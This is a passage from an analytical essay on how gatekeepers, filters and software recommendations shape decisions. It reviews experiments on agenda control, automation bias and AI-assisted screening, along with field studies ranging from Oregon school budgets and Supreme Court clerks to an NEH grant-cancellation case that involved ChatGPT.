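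Most chairs understood this. They put their own proposal first 61 per cent of the time, second 31 per cent and last 8 per cent, and the share who put it first grew over the rounds.

With secret ballots, the member in last place voted for the first proposal 48 per cent of the time if it came from an ordinary member, but only 19 per cent of the time if it came from the chair. With open ballots, where the chair could see how each member voted, the gap was smaller, at 76 against 60 per cent. Members in second place, who did better out of the order, supported chairs more than they supported others. These reactions roughly cancelled out, so a chair who took first place received about as much support as a member whom the computer had put there. Fischbacher and Schudy conclude that people blamed the chair for manipulating the agenda only when they lost by it.

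With secret ballots, chairs whose own proposal was voted on first and passed also voted for the third proposal 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for ordinary members. Perhaps the chairs felt responsible for the order they had chosen.

This kind of agenda control requires group members to know what the others want. Fischbacher and Schudy contrast their results with a 2011 experiment by Alessandra Casella, in which preferences were private and ballots secret. Members had little scope to trade votes, and chairs used the order of proposals to signal which ones they cared about most.

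Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, found that a designer who could set up subcommittees, appoint chairs and choose voting rules could steer a group towards the outcome he wanted, and that participants thought the process was fair. An organisation that asks its staff whether a procedure is fair may therefore learn very little about whether anyone is steering the outcome.

### The reluctance to give up authority

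In these committees, everybody knew from the start how much each option was worth to them. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested a game, based on Aghion and Tirole's model, in which players first have to find this out. The principal and the agent each choose an effort from 0 to 100, in steps of 5, which is their percentage chance of learning what every project pays.

The principal can give the agent the right to decide before either of them chooses how much effort to make. As in the model, delegating raises the principal's expected income when the agent's favourite project is worth nearly as much to her as her own. But principals delegated only about 40 per cent of the time in those situations.

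The principals had quite reasonable expectations of how hard agents would work, and on those expectations delegating would have earned them more in a clear majority of cases. Fehr and colleagues think an important reason principals didn't delegate more often was that they hated being overruled.

The game can test whether being overruled in itself makes principals less willing to delegate. When a principal delegates and the agent learns what the projects pay, he picks his favourite. She earns the same amount whether or not she also learned the values, but if she did, she sees him pass over the project that was best for her. Principals who had been overruled in this way were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had stayed uninformed, although both had been paid the same. In another version, a principal who delegated always stayed uninformed and so could not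 be overruled. Principals delegated significantly more often there, even though they had less to gain from it.

Effort also differed from what the theory predicted. Participants with the right to decide put in more effort than was profitable, and continued to do so throughout the experiment. Between 30 and 50 per cent of subordinates without that right, depending on the version, chose no effort, although a small effort cost so little that zero was almost never the best choice.

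Regret could explain both. A subordinate who finds the best project and then sees the person in charge choose a different one knows what he has missed, and he can avoid that regret by not looking. A person in charge who learns nothing may regret wasting the right to choose.

A principal can be much worse off if her agent gives up. In the worked example of Aghion and Tirole's model with α at 0.5 and k at 2, the principal's payoff was 0.44. If the agent makes no effort, the best she can do is investigate with probability 0.5, and her payoff falls to 0.25. She keeps full control over the decision, but half the time nobody has found a good project for her to choose.

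Fehr and colleagues found that Aghion and Tirole's model was right in its main predictions about the direction in which behaviour would change, though people put in more or less effort than it predicted. For the grant office, the results suggest that officials with formal authority will keep more real authority than the model implies, because they check more than they need to. Software's effort is fixed, so it does not fall as a discouraged subordinate's does.

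However, the principals in this experiment were reluctant to give up the right to choose, which an official keeps when she lets a program draw up her shortlist. She still signs the decision, nobody overrules her, and she never finds out that she would have preferred a file the program left out. If people hold on to authority because they dislike being overruled, that dislike may do nothing to stop them from delegating the filtering.

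### Recommendations with every option in view

Most experiments with software give people advice and leave all the options and evidence visible. An early example, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, used a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that monitored the system and recommended actions. They missed events that the instruments showed but the aid did not announce, and they followed wrong recommendations that reliable instruments contradicted. Participants without the aid monitored the system better.

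Researchers call both errors *automation bias*. The missed events are more like what happens with a shortlist, because people took the lack of an alert from the aid to mean that nothing was wrong. A glance at the instruments would have corrected them, but the grants official has no similarly quick way to check what the 960 rejected applications contain.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias, or too much trust in machines, in government with three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction that conflicted with other information, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 participants, the second, with 904, or the third, with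 1,345 civil servants.

These experiments are good evidence that calling an adviser an "algorithm" doesn't give its advice extra authority. They are much weaker evidence that officials resist advice, since people could defer equally often to a program and a human expert, and far too often to both. Who controls a decision depends more on how much people defer to the program than on whether they would defer as much to a human adviser.

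In the second experiment, people also followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, again regardless of its source. The civil servants in the third experiment did not. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade as people forget the scandal.

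Newer systems produce fluent recommendations about people, which may be harder to resist than a score. Most of the research on language models in hiring tests the program by itself. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), for example, cites tests for bias by race, gender and disability. It also cites one that measured what people did with the program's advice, which is more useful here.

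That study is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington. They asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. The candidates were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, as indicated by their names and membership of affinity groups. The researchers matched the résumés for quality. They also simulated the AI, so they could control how biased it was and whom it favoured.

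Without AI, or with AI recommendations that favoured no racial group, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. If equal rates mean a 50 per cent chance for each side, the recommendations raised a favoured candidate's chances by up to 40 percentage points, so Dahl's M was about 0.4 in the most extreme condition. Some people's choices shifted even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

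This is a large effect, and the comparison with no AI makes it unusually clear what the program changed. But the effect probably overstates how far people would follow a program against their own judgment. When two candidates are equally good, accepting the AI's suggestion does not lower the quality of the hire, and it saves the employer the effort of breaking a tie. We cannot tell from the experiment how many people would follow the AI to a plainly worse candidate. Still, many real shortlists contain candidates who are hard to separate, and a bias that only breaks ties would exclude a lot of people if an employer used the same program for every vacancy.

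The effect could change somewhat. People who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes.

### The same pages in a different order

Ranking leaves every option available but makes some easier to reach. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect*, isolated the effect of order in five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to read about candidates in an election. Everyone could open the same pages, but some participants saw pages favouring one candidate at the top of the results, while others saw pages favouring the rival there.

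The biased search rankings shifted voting preferences by 20 per cent or more, and people often showed no sign of having noticed the bias. The percentage is relative to a candidate's initial support, so a 20 per cent shift would raise that support from 50 participants in 100 to 60. In the first experiments, Americans read about an Australian election, so they knew little about the candidates and had no stake in the result. The last experiment tested eligible voters during India's 2014 national election, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to ignorance.

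Epstein, Robertson and colleagues then tested remedies in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), with 3,600 participants in 39 countries. A biased ranking with no warning shifted preferences by 39 per cent. An alert that the ranking was biased reduced this to 22.1 per cent, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8 per cent. People who saw the alerts clicked on more of the lower results and spent longer on them. Only alternating the results for the two candidates removed the effect entirely.

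For a ranked list of grant applications, this suggests that telling the official about a bias will help somewhat, and changing the order will help more. It also shows why it is useful to keep the lower-ranked applications in the system, since the alerts had their limited effect by getting people to look further down the list.

The voters in these experiments could also stop reading whenever they felt they knew enough. An official with a legal duty to consider each application might read further if she had time.

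### An answer in place of the sources

A summary can also leave every source available, but it is meant to save people from having to open them. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Sofia Eleni Spatharioti, David Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to research and compare products using either a traditional search engine or a language-model search tool that answered questions directly, assigned at random.

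Participants who used the language model finished faster, asked fewer but more complex questions, and enjoyed the experience more than those who used the search engine. They decided about as accurately when the model's information was reliable, but when it was wrong, they relied on it too much and made worse decisions.

This is what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption, in a form that an experimenter can switch on and off. Spatharioti and colleagues also tried restoring some of the missing uncertainty by colouring parts of the answers to show how confident the model was. People then spotted substantially more of the wrong information and made more accurate decisions overall, with little change in most other respects.

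Highlighting can only mark what is in the answer, so it can't show that a summary of a 25-page grant application left out the one paragraph about a charity's unusual success. The product questions also had answers that participants could have checked elsewhere. An official who reads a summary of a charity's prospects often can't find out for years whether it was misleading, so she has much less chance to learn when to distrust such summaries.

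### Removing options

In a few experiments, software that removes options helped people. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) asked people to say what an image showed. A program first narrowed the possible labels using conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets the designer choose how often the remaining set should contain the right answer. People had to choose from this set in one version of the program and could choose a label outside it in another.

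With 2,751 participants, the strict version, which made people choose from the program's set of labels, gave more accurate results than the version that let them overrule the program. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody working alone identifies 75 per cent of the images correctly. The program's set contains the right label 95 per cent of the time, and when it does, she picks that label nine times in ten because she has fewer labels to confuse her. She now gets 85.5 per cent right. She is bound to be wrong in the 5 per cent of cases where the program has removed the right label. If she were free to choose outside the set, she could get some of those cases right, but she would also go outside it in some cases where it contained the right label.

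Straitouri and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a series of connected decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. In the study, 1,600 participants played a game about containing wildfires. Some chose from options that an AI agent had narrowed at each step. They did about 30 per cent better than those who played alone, and slightly better than the AI agent did by itself.

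So removing options can improve decisions, as Donahue and colleagues' model of two imperfect judges predicted. But in both experiments the program was built to serve the person's own goal, a correct label or a smaller fire, and the researchers could score every choice against that goal. They also adjusted how much the program removed according to how well people did. Neither experiment tests a filter set up by someone whose goal differs from the chooser's, which is when agenda control becomes a problem. Kormendi and Plott did set a convener's interests against the committee's, but their convener was human and everyone could see the whole plane of options.

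The experiments on advice help fill this gap only for one applicant at a time. In that case, if a recommendation moves people to 90 per cent, removal must be at least as powerful. The accounts rule had an M of 0.5 over a charity that the official would otherwise have funded half the time. A negative recommendation that left the same charity a 10 per cent chance would have an M of 0.4, and no advice could have an M above 0.5.

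Removing applications that the official would have refused anyway doesn't change which grants are made, so a filter that removes 960 applications could influence the grants less than a recommendation between two good ones. The advice experiments can't show whether filters more often remove applications like these or ones the official might have granted, because the designers chose the options and usually made several of them attractive.

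Advice works by changing someone's mind, so whatever changes it back is a remedy. Alerts, colour-coding and a test of unconscious associations all reduced the influence of software in these experiments. If an official learns that the program that produces her shortlist is biased against young charities, she may change her mind completely, but the shortlist will still have none on it. The warning is useful only if she can also ask for the missing files. In an advice experiment, the number of people who reject the recommendation indicates how much independence they have kept. This measure doesn't work when a program has silently removed the alternative, because nobody can then reject its recommendation.

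An experiment to test this would not be difficult to run. Participants would earn different amounts for different projects and choose from a list that a program had drawn up for somebody with opposite interests. The researchers could vary the length of the list, whether participants knew how many projects were missing, and what it cost to see them. The earlier example with five projects implies that participants will do no better with a list of two than with a list of one. Real people might do better by refusing everything out of suspicion, as the committees in Chicago could refuse a greedy convener. They might also do worse, because a person who sees only two mediocre projects has little reason to suspect greed.

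## Field studies of human gatekeepers

Kormendi and Plott assigned preferences to their students, but field researchers can't do that with a school board or a Supreme Court justice. When a decision matches a gatekeeper's recommendation, the gatekeeper may have changed the decision or may have recommended what the decision-maker wanted anyway. Field researchers have had very uneven success in telling these explanations apart.

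### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school elections came close to Romer and Rosenthal's model of the budget setter. The state constitution determined the reversion point, and officials whose budget failed could hold another vote, up to eight a year depending on the law at the time. Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. Of these, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth.

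The reversion point varied widely across districts, so researchers could compare spending where it was high with spending where it was low. In Portland it was so high that the school board typically held no vote and ran the schools on the reversion amount. In many other districts it was too low to run the schools, and a few districts closed theirs for months after voters rejected proposed budgets. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) summarises the early estimates. Districts where a "no" vote threatened to close the schools spent about 15 per cent more per student than districts where the reversion was just high enough to keep them open. Districts that held no vote spent over 99 per cent of what the law allowed them to spend without one.

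Both results fit a board that wants more money than its voters do. But the 15 per cent figure comes from comparing different towns. Although the statistical model allowed for household income, the local cost of school taxes and the number of children, the comparison could still be distorted if voters in some towns care unusually strongly about education.

Voters also seemed unaware of much of the aid their schools received from the state, which made closure look more likely than it was. Suppose a district needs $700 per student to open its schools. If the budget fails, it will still have $300 from local sources and $500 from the state, enough to open them. A voter who doesn't know about the state money will expect them to close. The board can then get a larger budget passed without making any threat, as long as nobody corrects the mistake.

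### The safety net of 1987

A better test would keep the same districts and the same right to vote, and change only what happens after a rejection. Oregon made such a change on 19 May 1987, when 55.5 per cent of voters approved a constitutional amendment. According to the ballot title in Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*, a district could now levy as much for operations as in the year before without asking voters again. If a board found that its schools might close for lack of funds, it had to use this power and cut its budget to fit. Voters could still reject a larger levy.

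*The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) used this change to test the setter model again. Before 1987 the reversion was often zero or very low, and from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. The paper found that this safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. Shared preferences cannot easily explain this, because if the boards had already been proposing what the median voter wanted, changing the penalty for voting no should have made little difference to what they could pass.

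The change took effect statewide at once, so other events of 1987 could have contributed. Districts that already had a high reversion are a useful comparison, because the net changed less for them. Only 100 of Oregon's 303 districts had no tax base, a permanent levy that voters did not have to renew each year (Mathis, 1989, *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*).

The safety net also preserved whatever the boards had already won. In the earlier example, where the median voter wants a budget of 100 and the reversion is 20, the setter gets 180. Under the new rule, 180 becomes next year's reversion, and voters cannot lower it by voting no. Only inflation erodes its real value. If prices rise by 5 per cent a year, a budget held at 180 is worth about 155 after three years.

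By May 1989, 48 districts had fallen into the safety net. Mathis reports that Josephine County had $800,000 less revenue than two years earlier and had laid off 65 employees. It had no music, art or physical-education teachers, and for a time it ran no school buses. Rejecting a budget no longer closed the schools, but it still led to cuts. Some voters who rejected budgets might have approved them if the alternative had been closure, but the number of districts in the safety net can't show how many.

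### What the margin of victory shows in New York

School boards in New York had a weaker threat. Outside the cities, each district had to hold at least one budget vote a year. If the budget failed, the board could adopt a "contingency" budget, which kept the schools open but might mean cutting activities such as interscholastic sports. Romer and colleagues studied 544 of these districts in 1975–76 and used the size of the "yes" vote as evidence of what each board wanted.

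Suppose again that the median voter wants 100 and the reversion is 60. If the board shares the median voter's view, it proposes 100, and everyone whose ideal is above 80 votes yes, a comfortable majority. If the board wants as much as possible, it proposes 140, and barely half vote yes. Nobody knows the median voter's ideal, so a researcher can't tell from the budget alone which kind of board proposed it, but the margin of the vote gives a clue.

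Voters rejected the first proposal in 142 of the 544 districts, but the average "yes" vote across all districts was 63 per cent. The statistical model predicted much lower approval in larger districts, falling from 65 per cent in a district with 500 students to 54.6 per cent in one with 3,179, the average size, and 43.7 per cent in one with 20,000. These results suggest that small districts proposed roughly what the median voter wanted, while large ones asked for as much as they could get.

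But residents of large districts may disagree more with each other. If voters' ideals are spread evenly between 70 and 130, a proposal of 100 gets 83 per cent of the vote against a reversion of 60. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 200, the same proposal gets 60 per cent. In both cases the board is proposing the median voter's ideal. Romer and colleagues concluded that greater disagreement was the main reason size mattered, although they still thought large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers. They could not measure the reversion in districts that passed a budget, so they could not separate its effect from that of disagreement among voters.

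The repeat votes are better evidence that boards were ambitious. When a board lost and tried again, the average "yes" vote was around 50 per cent whatever the size of the district, and the first result was only weakly correlated with the second (0.21). These boards seem to have come back with the most they thought they could pass. A board that wanted to please its voters and had misjudged them would presumably have come back with something popular.

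Oregon's large school districts also seem to have sought more spending than voters wanted. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986 and found that the large ones used low reversions and implicit threats of closure to obtain it.

### One manager and a computer purchase

A manager who briefs company directors can filter information privately, whereas a school board has to put its proposal to the public. Andrew Pettigrew studied a large English firm that made four decisions about buying computers between 1957 and 1968. Several manufacturers competed for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972) describes how the head of the department responsible for computing, whom Pettigrew calls Jim Kenny, influenced the choice.

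The directors had formal authority over the purchase but knew little about computers. Kenny was the intermediary between them and the people who understood the machines, including his own technical managers and the manufacturers' sales staff. Some of his subordinates preferred other machines, but they had much less access to the board than he did. The company bought from the manufacturer he favoured.

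Pettigrew observed the firm from inside, interviewed the people involved, and analysed the documents that went to the board. He counted how often Kenny's reports treated each competing manufacturer favourably or unfavourably, and found that they leaned towards Kenny's choice. Because Pettigrew also knew what the subordinates thought, he could compare the advice that existed in the company with the advice that reached the directors. He could therefore observe what a gatekeeper kept back, which Bachrach and Baratz's critics had said nobody could do.

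The comparison shows that the filter was biased, but not how much the bias mattered, because no second board received a balanced report. The directors might have bought the same machine after hearing everyone, perhaps because they trusted the manufacturer or liked its price. Kenny might also have favoured that machine partly because he expected the directors to approve it. The study also covered a single firm, at a time when very few directors could have judged a computer for themselves. A similar study of a purchase that directors understood, such as a new warehouse, might have found that the gatekeeper had much less influence.

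### The Supreme Court's clerks

The US Supreme Court has far more decisions on record. A party that lost in a lower court can ask it to hear the case by filing a petition for certiorari, and the Court takes the case if four of the nine justices agree. In the five terms from 2008 to 2012, the Court received about 7,800 petitions a year and granted about 76.

The Supreme Court justices who take part in the "cert pool" share the work of reading petitions. ABA Journal's *Cert Pool Clerks Getting Stingier While Docket Shrinks, Study Says* traces the pool to a 1972 suggestion by Justice Lewis Powell. One randomly chosen law clerk summarises each petition and recommends whether to grant it, and every justice in the pool receives the memo. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch do not take part.

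A clerk in the pool is a weaker gatekeeper than the grants staff, since any justice can still read any petition and each justice's own clerks can comment on the memo. But with thousands of petitions a year, the memo may be all that most justices see. Palmer's *The "Bermuda Triangle?"* reports a complaint by Kenneth Starr, a former clerk and solicitor general, that petitions worthy of the justices' attention go into the pool and never come out. But Palmer found only limited evidence that the pool influenced the agenda.

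The best-known figure comes from research by David Stras, himself a former clerk, which found that clerks and justices agreed more than 98 per cent of the time across the whole docket (cited in Blake, Hacker and Hopwood, *Seasonal Affective Disorder*, 2015). It is much weaker support for Starr than it seems, because a clerk and a Court that each reject nearly all petitions will usually agree even if they choose at random. Suppose each rejects 99 per cent of petitions and picks the other 1 per cent by a separate lottery. Both will reject 98.01 per cent of the petitions and both will accept 0.01 per cent, so they will agree 98.02 per cent of the time. If each accepts 2.5 per cent, which ABA Journal gives as the pool's rate of grant recommendations in the 1984 and 1985 terms, they will still agree about 95 per cent of the time.

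Clerks and justices both reject many hopeless petitions, which raises their agreement rate without showing that the clerks influenced the justices. Stras also found that the Court consistently took more cases than the pool recommended, so the justices were at least sometimes willing to take a case despite a negative memo.

It makes more sense to look at petitions that at least one justice asked to discuss, which make up the Court's "discuss list". *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting* (Black, Boyd and Bryan, 2014) uses petitions on this list from the 1986 to 1993 terms. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices followed the clerk's recommendation in 75 per cent of about 9,500 votes.

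Even the 75 per cent figure doesn't measure influence, because a clerk may be predicting the justices' votes, like Dahl's chameleon. In *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, Black and Boyd criticized earlier studies for not controlling for the reasons a justice might have voted the same way without the clerk.

Researchers can test whether the same advice carries more weight when it comes from a different person. Black and colleagues found that justices were significantly more likely to follow a recommendation to grant a petition if the clerk worked for a justice with similar political views. As Blake and colleagues describe Black and Boyd's earlier results, the clerk's politics made a significant difference only for petitions of middling quality, about 27 per cent of the sample, and not for very strong or very weak ones. For the middling petitions, a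 justice was 20 per cent less likely to agree with an ideologically distant clerk's recommendation to grant.

This may well reflect trust. But a conservative clerk might also spot the cases that a conservative justice wants to hear, and then the two would agree more often even if the justice never opened the memo. Controlling for the quality of the petition reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since two equally strong petitions can interest different justices.

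Some direct evidence suggests that the justices' staff did not trust all memos equally. In interviews that the political scientist H. W. Perry published in 1991, clerks said one justice's clerks slanted their memos for strategic reasons. Clerks in other chambers went back through those cases to correct the account of the facts. Agreement with the slanted memos could have been low even though they took up a great deal of everyone's time.

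### New clerks and summer petitions

Blake and colleagues found a more convincing comparison in the Court's calendar. New clerks arrive in July, get a few days of training, and start work on the petitions that have piled up over the summer. The justices consider these at a single meeting in late September, the Long Conference. Former clerks describe denial as the safe recommendation for a beginner, because a clerk who recommends hearing a bad case may be embarrassed in front of nine justices but will probably never hear about a good case they recommended against.

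Litigants have little control over when a lower court finishes with their case, so summer petitions should be about as good as the rest. Blake and colleagues compared summer petitions with similar ones from other times of year, using a random sample from Justice Harry Blackmun's papers for the 1987 to 1993 terms. Clerks were 36 per cent less likely to recommend a grant in their early memos. Blake and colleagues estimate that, as a result, the Court was 16 per cent less likely to grant a summer petition.

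This comes close to changing the filter while keeping the same decision-makers. The justices and the law are the same in September as in January, but the workload is heavier in September. Between 2008 and 2012, the justices dealt with an average of 1,849 petitions at the Long Conference. Tired justices might reject more petitions whatever the clerks recommend.

The new clerks' caution seems to be only one reason the Court grants so few petitions at the Long Conference. SCOTUSblog reports an estimate that the Court would take about 15 per cent more cases there if clerks recommended review as often in their early memos as in later ones. The Court granted an average of 11 cases at that meeting in the 2008 to 2012 terms, so the increase would be one or two cases. If it had granted petitions there at the same rate as during the rest of the year, it would have taken about 20. By this rough calculation,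 which combines figures from different periods, the clerks' caution explains less than a fifth of the gap.

The quality of the petitions is also hard to measure independently. Blake and colleagues took several of their indicators from the clerks' memos, including whether lower courts had disagreed about the law. A nervous clerk might both miss such a disagreement and recommend denial. The researchers checked for this and found no significant change over the year in petition quality as measured from the memos. They excluded petitions from people too poor to pay the filing fee, so the study offers little evidence about prisoners who write their own petitions, for whom a clerk's patience may matter most.

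### Forcing a vote in the US House

In the US House of Representatives, a majority can pass a bill, but the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins measured this control by counting "rolls", votes in which most of a party opposes a bill that passes anyway. Leaders who control the floor should be able to block bills that would roll their own party, and the majority party was very rarely rolled.

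This is the agreement problem again. Keith Krehbiel, another political scientist, has argued that preferences alone could produce a similar pattern. If the majority party's members are closer to the middle of the House than the minority's, they will lose fewer votes even if nobody controls the floor. The bills that never get a vote would help settle the question, but they have no roll-call records.

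If 218 members, a majority of the full House, sign a discharge petition, they can bring a bill to the floor against the leaders' wishes. Signing is public, and a member of the majority party who signs defies the people who control campaign money and committee seats. Petitions therefore succeeded very rarely for decades, but at least four reached 218 signatures between March 2025 and January 2026.

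| Subject | Reached 218 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy voting for new parents | March 2025 | No vote on the proposal; its sponsor accepted a compromise |
| Release of the Jeffrey Epstein files | November 2025 | House passed it 427–1; it became law |
| Union bargaining rights for federal workers | November 2025 | House passed it 231–195 in December |
| Three-year extension of health insurance subsidies | December 2025 | House passed it 230–196 in January 2026 |

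The votes on bargaining rights and insurance subsidies are the clearest evidence of gatekeeping. Speaker Mike Johnson had not scheduled either bill, and each won a majority once it reached the floor. If House leaders had just been following the preferences of the House, they would have brought the bills up themselves, or the bills would have failed.

The vote on the Epstein files is harder to interpret. At least 209 members who had not signed the petition voted for the bill. Some may have wanted it all along but been afraid to sign. Others may have opposed it but been unwilling to vote against it publicly, particularly after President Trump dropped his opposition two days before the vote. Forcing a public vote changes the choice members face, so a lopsided result can exaggerate how many of them the gatekeeper had been frustrating.

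The leaders' response to the proxy-voting petition also shows how gatekeepers can use control of procedure to protect their power. In April 2025 they tried to block the petition by adding a provision to an unrelated procedural measure. Nine Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat that measure by 222 to 206, and the leaders then negotiated. A majority had to win a separate procedural vote before it could use the petition.

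Four petitions are a poor basis for estimating how often leaders overrule a majority, because members organise petitions for bills they think a majority wants. A petition that stops at 200 signatures is also weak evidence that a bill lacks a majority, since some members would vote for the bill but won't sign. And a House majority doesn't control the Senate, which rejected a three-year extension of the subsidies in December, before the House passed one.

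### Procurement in Pakistan

A field experiment can go further by giving authority to some people at random. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, with 600 officials in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan, who bought everyday supplies for government offices. The spending needed approval from monitors in the provincial accounts office, who checked the paperwork.

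The researchers worked with the provincial government to shift authority from monitors to officials. One group of officials could spend more cash without prior approval and received a definite list of the documents a monitor could ask for. A second group was eligible for bonuses for good purchasing, a third had both changes, and a comparison group had neither.

Greater autonomy reduced prices by 9 per cent with no loss of quality, so the same budget could buy about 10 per cent more. The effect was larger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where monitors did not cause delays. If suppliers charge more because they expect a slow monitor to delay their payment, an official can do little to earn a bonus.

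These monitors had a veto but did not choose which goods or suppliers the officials considered. Their influence came partly from timing, as Aghion and Tirole's model of urgency would predict, though here the superior was the one who could delay. Officials with more autonomy also spent more time on purchasing, much as that model predicts for a subordinate who gains the right to decide.

Random assignment deals with shared preferences better than any of the other designs. On average, the officials who gained autonomy had the same tastes, honesty and skill as those who did not, so the difference in prices must come from the change in authority. But researchers cannot tell from prices whose wishes prevailed. Autonomy could have produced better bargains because officials controlled purchases, or because suppliers got their money sooner. The results also come from standard goods, such as pens,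 whose prices are easy to compare. It would have been harder to judge who made the better choice of a school principal or a research grant.

### Which designs separate influence from agreement

Pettigrew's method is better than an agreement rate because it compares what people inside an organisation wanted to say with what reached the top. It can show that someone slanted the information, but we can only guess how that affected the decision.

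To measure that effect, researchers need something that changes the gatekeeper's power or advice without changing what the decision-maker wants. Oregon's safety net changed the gatekeeper's power in whole districts, and inexperienced clerks changed the advice on petitions every summer. Both comparisons assume that nothing else changed at the same time. That is easier to believe for Oregon, where some districts already had high reversions, than for a September meeting with 1,849 petitions. Discharge petitions bypass the gatekeeper while House membership stays almost the same, but only for bills that somebody chose to fight for.

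The Punjab experiment is the best protected against these problems, but it changed who needed permission, not which options anyone saw. None of the five studies randomly varied a shortlist and then recorded what a real official chose from it. The Supreme Court's practice of assigning petitions to clerks at random comes close to doing so, because two equally good petitions can reach a generous clerk and a strict one by chance.

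Suppose generous clerks recommend granting 2 per cent of their petitions and strict ones 1 per cent, and the Court grants 1.2 per cent of the first group and 1.0 per cent of the second. For every 1,000 petitions, the generous clerks make 10 extra recommendations and the Court takes 2 extra cases. The Court therefore accepts about one in five of the recommendations that depend on which clerk wrote the memo. This fraction would measure the clerks' influence, even if clerks and justices agreed on 98 per cent of everything else. It would apply only to borderline petitions, since every clerk recommends the obvious ones, and researchers would need many thousands of memos to estimate it precisely.

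## Automated filters in use: case reports and audits

A program can leave a much fuller record than a law clerk does, but outsiders seldom see it unless somebody sues. Lawsuits and reporting show roughly how three American systems worked. The evidence is strongest on the use of ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants, where a federal court based its ruling on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. For Medicare's AI-assisted review of treatments, the rules are known and there is an early estimate of the effects. The case against Workday, which sells hiring software, still consists of allegations that the company denies.

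### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives and teaching. By law its chair decides who gets a grant, usually after hearing from a council of 26 private citizens. The federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) explains in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that expert panels normally assess the proposals, the staff make recommendations, and the council reviews them before the chair decides. An acting chair testified that chairs follow the council more than 90 per cent of the time because they trust the peer review.

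In early 2025, executive orders required agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. NEH staff rated every grant made since January 2021 as having a low, medium or high connection to these subjects, or as "not applicable". They gave their spreadsheet to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the Executive Office of the President. Neither man had worked in government or grant-making before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and had made lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

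Fox then used ChatGPT to find reasons to terminate more grants from among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

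The words "at all" set a very low cut-off. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, saying they would give insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to change their building codes, but its explanation only restated the description and added "#DEI". McMahon suspects that ChatGPT supplied such reasons because Fox's repeated requests implied that he wanted them. That is possible, but the prompt alone could explain many of the answers. Most research on human history relates in some way to a group of people, though the plastics answer looks like a plain mistake.

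Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, received lists that combined the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's answers. Each grant had a yes or no and a one-line "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had been involved. Fox and Cavanaugh had looked at the short description, the size of the grant and how much money was left, but had not read any of the applications.

At 120 characters each, the 1,162 rationales come to about 23,000 words, which a person can read in an hour and a half, so the volume of reading was not McDonald's problem. The case is an extreme form of uncertainty absorption, because even the people who supplied the conclusions had never seen the evidence.

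McDonald still noticed that some of the rationales made no sense. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that a grant should continue if its rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent most of them the next day from an address outside the agency. Their lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel. They spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

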